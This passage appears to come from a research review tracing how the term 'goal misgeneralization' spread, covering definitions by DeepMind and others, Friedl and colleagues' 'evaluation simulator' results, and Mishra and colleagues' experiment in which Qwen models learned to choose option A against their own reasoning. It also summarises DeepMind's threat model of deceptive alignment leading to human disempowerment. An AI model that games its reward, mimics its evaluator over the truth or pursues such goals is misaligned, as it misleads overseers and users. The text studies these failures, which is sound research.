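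The comparison with the best policy for U serves part of the purpose of DeepMind's capability condition. If an invisible coin could be anywhere in a level, even the best policy might often miss it, so an agent that ran to the end might not do badly enough by comparison to meet the definition. If the invisible coin were always in the same spot near the middle, the best policy for that distribution would go there, and the agent would meet the definition. DeepMind's test depends instead on what this particular agent could quickly learn.

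Friedl and colleagues developed the definition to study whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In one of their examples, a model is trained on a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. All the training labels are right, so "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" perform equally well in training. The two policies give different labels when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a model that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator.

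The paper proves two results about evaluation simulators:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training objective under all shifts is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that it doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others.

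These results closely match DeepMind's pair. In this model, the bad outcome is certain if the feedback is incorrect, and possible if the feedback is correct only in training.

The definition doesn't fit the second result well. The training objective U there is to match the evaluator's best guess, and an evaluation simulator does that everywhere, so it never scores badly on U. A model that gives the true labels scores badly on U wherever the engineer is usually wrong, while being optimal for a different objective. Read literally, the definition therefore assigns goal misgeneralization to the truthful model. The earlier definitions have the same flaw, since they count a boat as failing when it gives up points to win the race.

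### A test of capability in language models

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes close to meeting DeepMind's capability condition, although they don't adopt it as a requirement. They converted school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. The models were therefore rewarded only for correct answers, but they could earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. Mishra and colleagues then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct option in random positions.

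Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got about 67 percent right after training with shuffled options. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A about 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Several larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate after the same training.

Low accuracy alone could mean that the models had lost the ability to do the mathematics, so the researchers compared each model's written reasoning with its final choice. A separate language model, used as a judge, found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong in about 66 percent of the test problems. A simpler check, which only looked for the correct final number, put the figure at about 19 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both figures were far lower after training with shuffled options. In one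 response, the reasoning explicitly rejected A, but the final choice was A.

Mishra and colleagues next trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. In Qwen2.5-3B, both measures fell almost to zero. This resembles DeepMind's tuning test, since a little training was enough to make the model use a skill it apparently still had. The researchers did not compare these models with one learning the task from scratch, but the models could already do much of the mathematics before the biased training.

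Other models recovered less completely. After the extra training, two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 percent of 50 questions about other subjects. The question set is small, and the researchers treat the result only as an indication that the habit can persist in areas the correction didn't cover.

### Why writers adopted these parts

As is well documented, the ICML paper adopted Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization", so the two most obvious papers to cite used the same name. This very likely helped it displace "objective robustness", since anyone looking for the 2021 paper on arXiv now finds the new title.

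Writers rarely explain why they prefer one framing, so the other explanations rest mainly on how well they fit the pattern of use.

DeepMind's definition covers any learning system, including language models, while the ICML paper's covers only reinforcement learning. Mishra and colleagues note this advantage, writing that Langosco and colleagues introduced the failure and Shah and colleagues "generalized" it. The advantage has shrunk because developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning, as Mishra and colleagues did, and the ICML definition covers those models too. *Self-Modeling Interventions* uses the ICML wording to discuss language models without apparent difficulty.

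The pairing with specification gaming probably helped more. Surveys and policy documents can use it to present two sources of misalignment with different remedies, and ten of the sixteen works use some version of it. The underlying division predates DeepMind's work. Hubinger and colleagues had separated outer from inner alignment in 2019, and the 2021 paper used the agent's score to distinguish objective robustness failure from reward misspecification. DeepMind replaced "inner alignment" with a name that doesn't require a mesa-optimizer.

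Researchers may have found the new term easier to use than the older one because it makes no claim about internal search. That can't explain a preference for DeepMind's paper, because the 2021 and ICML definitions don't require internal search either. Some later writers have brought internal goals back. *AI Deception* describes an AI that "develops internal objectives", and Ngo and colleagues discuss both behaviour and what they call internally-represented goals, the outcomes a system favours when it plans. *The Veto Variable* treats mesa-optimization as a separate route to a wrong goal, whereas the original definitions would include a mesa-optimizer whose behaviour met their criteria.

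DeepMind also had a wider reach than a group of researchers who had met through AI Safety Camp. Google DeepMind (2022) published a blog post about the failure on 7 October, three days after the paper appeared. Its 2025 safety document has 30 authors and makes goal misgeneralization half of its account of misalignment. One of them, Tom Everitt, also co-wrote *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. This overlap makes influence plausible, but none of this evidence shows that outside writers chose DeepMind's framing because it came from DeepMind. Several of them cite the ICML paper first or quote its definition.

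### The influence of the ICML experiments

Later work still uses the ICML paper's examples, even where it doesn't use the paper's definition. The *International AI Safety Report*, *Superintelligent Agents*, *Institutional AI* and Mishra and colleagues all explain the failure with the coin example. *Institutional AI* adds the maze with the cheese, and Ngo and colleagues use the keys and chests. *Institutional AI* also takes Gopher's redundant questions from DeepMind's paper, and Ngo and colleagues take InstructGPT's answers about crimes, which they call a speculative example. The coin example is easier to explain than these two, and nobody disputes what the reward was.

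Sceptics also argue about the ICML experiments. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake, and could explain even more easily why pursuing worse goals would be. It also describes giving a model the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

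That reply shows that the model understood the limits of a goal stated in a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about goals acquired in training. Ngo and colleagues point out that training determines a model's goals by selecting whatever scores well and suits its inductive biases, even if the model understands what its developers wanted. The models that worked out the right answer and then chose A demonstrate, on a small scale, the difference between understanding the intended goal and pursuing it.

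The sceptical paper is more convincing when it argues that no known example comes close to the catastrophic pursuit of a goal, and that many involve very simple systems. DeepMind conceded something similar in an April 2025 document. It described deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues an unwanted long-term goal and disempowers people to achieve it, as the result of specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and growing capabilities together. Of these, DeepMind was least certain about goal misgeneralization, because the known examples had not produced long-term goals. It rated that step "very unlikely to plausible", depending on a model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.
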